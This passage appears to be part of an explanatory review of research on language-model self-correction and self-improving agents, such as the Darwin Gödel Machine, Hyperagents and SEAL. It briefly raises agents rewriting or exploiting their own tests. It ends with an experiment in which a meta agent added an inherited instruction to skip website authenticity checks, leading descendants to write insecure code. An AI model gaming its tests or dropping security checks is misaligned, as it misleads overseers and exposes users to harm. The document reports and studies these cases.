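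It is therefore unclear how much the separation itself contributed. The main comparison has no condition in which one model receives the verifier's training and then both answers and checks. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a model could do fairly well. Even so, keeping the two separate lets engineers improve the verifier without risking changes to how the author writes.

Tie and colleagues' results for Reflexion show the effect of new information more directly. With tools such as web search, the method averaged 89.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 per cent without them. On questions that require combining facts, it averaged 88.0 per cent with tools and 69.5 per cent without. Outside information can also mislead. Tie and colleagues attributed 22 per cent of the failed corrections they classified to outdated or incorrect evidence that the model had retrieved.

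### When the feedback is perfect

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out misleading feedback by giving 19 models writing tasks whose rules a program can check, such as writing an exact number of words and including certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported every remaining fault, including how many words to add or remove. The models could revise each text up to eight times.

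This is like giving every model the flawless critic from the last row of the earlier table, so only the ability to repair varies. Averaged over three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0 per cent, and the small Qwen3 1.7B 17.4 per cent. Size wasn't the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0 per cent. Differences in the first drafts don't explain the gaps either. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than theirs.

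In 85 per cent of the failures on exact length, the model produced at least one draft identical to an earlier one. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged when told to add up to 20 words or remove up to 10. So a complete and correct list of faults is not enough for some models, although the best ones now use it almost perfectly on tasks like these. The tasks don't show how well a model would repair a flawed argument, whose fault can't be stated as a number of words.

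Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier attempts were hindering its revisions. When Llama 3.1 8B began to repeat itself, they deleted the previous drafts and feedback, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. This made the next revision 42 percentage points more likely to stop repeating, but raised final success by only about 11 points, to 21.7 per cent. For other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely. The weights, the current draft and the latest feedback were the same in both conditions, so a model's ability to correct itself can depend on which of its earlier attempts remain in its context.

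## Agents that rewrite their own code

When a language model revises an answer, its weights stay the same, so it gets no better or worse at reviewing the next one. Some recent systems also change the part that does the reviewing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large trained network, usually a language model. The scaffold is the ordinary code around it, including the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that turn the model into an agent. A system can change itself by retraining the model or by editing the scaffold, and editing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo.

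### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Such a proof is impractical for an agent built on a language model, because whether a new search tool helps, for example, depends on how the model uses it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a foundation model whose scaffold gives it one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following steps.

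1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's code and its attempts at test tasks, and writes an instruction for one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The parent stays there too.

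The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the test tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real Python projects, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. We should expect a smaller gain on the full set, because the agent with the best score on 50 tasks probably got that score partly by luck.

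The improvements carried over to another benchmark and another foundation model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved scaffold solved 59.5 per cent.

Some of the changes were better tools, such as one that replaces specific text instead of a whole file. Others changed how the agent worked, so that it made several attempts at a task and used another call to a foundation model to choose the best one. The first agent had no component for comparing solutions, so in this case a program added a monitor to itself.

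Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications. The resulting agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that better coding agents also made better changes to agents. The design depends on this link because it directly tests only how well an agent codes, not how well it modifies itself.

### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier project also led by Jenny Zhang, is hard to extend beyond programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't thereby get better at editing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change the procedure that writes its instructions. Another component could improve that procedure, but that component would need improving too, which leads to the same kind of regress as a monitor that needs a monitor.

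A hyperagent avoids the regress by combining two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a foundation model and returns the reply, and its meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

One cycle works as follows.

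1. **Choosing a parent.** The system gives every agent in the archive a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n), where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of its offspring that run. It then chooses at random in proportion to these weights. Suppose m is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.10. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to choose it despite its lower score.
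2. **Editing.** The parent's meta agent can look at the archive, earlier test results and the number of rounds left. It edits a copy of the whole program.
3. **Testing.** The new hyperagent attempts a few tasks, and goes on to the rest only if it does well enough.
4. **Storing.** If the new program runs, it joins the archive with its score.

In one run, the system had to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected papers. An earlier version had been right about 63 per cent of the papers but had rejected too many good ones. The 66th version accepted 94 per cent and was right about only 52 per cent. The meta agent recorded in a memory file that recent edits had overcorrected, and then wrote explicit criteria for rejection. An earlier meta agent had added the memory file without anyone telling the system to keep one.

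### How much does an editable modifier help?

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians with 95 per cent confidence intervals. On the full Polyglot set, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 (interval 0.231 to 0.280), a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

They also tried two tasks besides repairing software. One was predicting conference decisions, scored by accuracy. The other was writing reward functions, the formulas used to score a simulated four-legged robot during its training. Agents practised on reward functions for walking forward, then had to write one that would train the robot to raise its body as high as possible.

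| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original instruction procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
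| Darwin Gödel Machine, procedure customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. One later agent accepted 99 per cent of papers and still scored 0.49, so an agent that had learned only the format could get about half the answers right. The gain from about 0.5 to 0.710 is a better measure of what the agents learned about judging papers.

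Freezing the meta agent made the results significantly worse on both tasks. But the frozen meta agent was the crude one from the start of the run, and it usually failed even to fix the answer format. The Darwin Gödel Machine with a customised procedure couldn't edit that procedure either, yet hyperagents did not do significantly better. The results therefore show that a poor modifier benefits from being able to change itself, but not that a good one needs to. The practical advantage of hyperagents may be that nobody has to design a new procedure for each kind of task.

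### Taking the modifier to a new subject

If the meta agents had become better at making improvements, they should also be useful for a task they had never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. An agent had to label each solution incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and its score was the share of its labels that matched human experts' labels.

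The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design, and separated the edits to the task agent from the edits to the meta agent so they could transfer either part alone. In every condition, they froze the meta agent and let it generate new task agents for 50 rounds.

| Transferred part | Median improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
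| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to general habits such as recording scores, comparing versions and keeping notes on what had worked. The transfer test is better evidence than the earlier comparison because it measures the modifier's skill separately from that of the agent it modifies. When they transferred agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine in the same way, the median improvement was zero.

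Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that anyone who claims to have a better improvement procedure should test it against the old one under comparable conditions. The transfer experiment partly does this by giving each meta agent 50 rounds, but the amount of computation in a round can vary. An evolved meta agent may call the foundation model more often, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage may come from using more computation in each round.

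The transferred hyperagents' advantage also seems to be mainly speed. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Both groups began with a score of zero. The original agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the transferred hyperagents' zero to the change of subject.

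### A model that writes its own training data

Both of these systems edit the scaffold and leave the foundation model unchanged. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, which edits the model instead. It works in four steps.

1. The model receives something new, such as a passage of text, and writes a "self-edit". This contains material for the model to train on, and may also specify settings for the training.
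2. A training program uses the self-edit to change the model's weights.
3. A test measures how well the changed model performs.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that led to good performance, so that the model writes better ones in future.

If the passage describes a bridge, the model might restate it as a list of separate facts and their consequences, then train on the list. If it can later answer questions about the bridge without seeing the passage, it receives a reward for writing a useful list.

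SEAL uses the same weights to answer questions and to write the self-edits that determine how it adapts, so training on facts about a bridge could also affect how it writes its next self-edit. Zhang and colleagues separated the two abilities in hyperagents by sorting edits into files, which researchers can't do with SEAL. An engineer can read a changed line in a scaffold, but would find it much harder to tell what a small change to millions of weights has done.

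In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that self-edits in SEAL can only supply training data and settings to a fixed training method.

### What current systems leave fixed

Pu and colleagues distinguish three things that a self-improving system might change, and illustrate them with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. It could add an instruction to run tests first, which changes how it does the task. It could change its rule for selecting training examples to include more cases of missed tests, which changes how it learns. Or it could change its procedure for revising such rules, for instance by comparing several candidate rules instead of adjusting one. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can also make the last kind of change and then reuse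 the new procedure.

Methods that automatically choose a learning algorithm usually can't change their own search rule. Hyperagents can change how they search because the meta agent's code is editable, though much of the system still stays fixed.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | The foundation model, the procedure that writes instructions, the choice of parents and the tests |
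| Hyperagents | The whole scaffold, including the meta agent | The foundation model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and, in the main runs, the choice of parents |
| SEAL | The model's weights, through training data and settings | The method of applying a self-edit and the test that supplies the reward |

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, the agents soon arrived at versions of a well-known rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. Their average score on paper review and robot reward design was 0.491 (0.387 to 0.512), compared with 0.428 (0.407 to 0.432) for random choice throughout and 0.532 (0.384 to 0.586) for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was significant, so there is no clear evidence yet that letting agents rewrite this rule helps.

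A stronger reason to keep the scoring fixed is that if an agent could rewrite its own tests, a higher score might only mean that the tests had become easier. Fixed tests don't remove this problem altogether, because an agent may still learn to exploit their weaknesses.

Older systems also needed an outside standard. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It could modify its own rules for solving problems, but according to Schmidhuber, its success depended heavily on a human user who looked at the results and removed unproductive rules. Current systems rely on a set of test tasks for much of this evaluation and selection.

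In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the hyperagents' progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never changed. The researchers do not claim that hyperagents improve at an accelerating rate. They also accept that every working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, and present hyperagents as moving that boundary outward.

### Is there still an extra part?

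The meta agent remains a distinct component even though it shares a program with the task agent, which is why Zhang and colleagues could transfer it alone. The regress stops because the meta agent can edit its own code, so the design doesn't need a higher level to edit it. A critic who says that machines need a separate component to correct themselves could therefore accept hyperagents as an example, but the example doesn't support the further claim that each correction requires another component.

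Some corrections added components, including the memory file and the routine that compared several solutions, which fits Lucas's description of an old machine with a new part. Others only replaced existing instructions, as when the meta agent rewrote the criteria for rejecting papers. Both kinds changed the program's behaviour, so whether a correction adds a part seems to matter less than Lucas thought.

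The agent repairs its own code, but the most important extra component, the evidence of a fault, comes largely from outside the program it can edit. The hyperagent that accepted 94 per cent of papers could have counted its acceptances without help, but it needed the conferences' real decisions to find out that it was right only 52 per cent of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets even more help. The prompt that produces its instructions for SWE-bench includes the official tests for a task, which the agent couldn't see while working on it.

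This doesn't distinguish machines from people, who also learn about many of their mistakes from other people or from the world. But it means we can learn little from these experiments about whether an agent could improve itself without outside evidence.

### One system or a population?

The spelling program replaces its old rules with better ones when it adds an exception to its table. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and in a hyperagent, by contrast, the parent edits a copy of itself and stays in the archive with its faults uncorrected. The system may later choose the same parent again and produce a different child from it. The children all continue one parent but differ from one another, like the copies of the chess program that lost different games.

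Zhang and colleagues compare the process to Darwinian evolution, and it does have inheritance, variation and selection. But the variation is directed, unlike genetic mutation, because a meta agent chooses its edits after reading test results and can also use notes from earlier versions. The archive is therefore as much like a workshop whose members copy and revise one another's designs as it is like a breeding population.

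The version without an archive comes closest to a single agent that corrects itself, because each new hyperagent replaces the one before it. It did much worse than the full system on both tasks. One bad edit can make such an agent worse at editing itself, and it has no earlier version to return to. With an archive, the system can also keep a low-scoring version that leads to a better one. In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, performance dropped twice along the lineage that led to the best agent.

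We can still describe the whole arrangement as one self-correcting system if we count the archive as its memory. The procedure that selects, edits and tests agents then corresponds to Turing's complete rules, and the agents correspond to entries in the chess program's table. This description is useful for deciding whether to pay for another hundred rounds. But anyone who deploys one agent from the archive needs to know about that particular agent, and its parent's test results may not apply to it.

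A fault in one agent can spread to its descendants. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave hyperagents tasks involving websites that certified their own identity. In response, the meta agent added a lasting instruction to skip the usual check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of harmless tasks. Deleting the agent that first received the instruction would not remove it from the descendants, which have their own copies. An engineer would have to find those descendants using the archive's record of which agent produced which.
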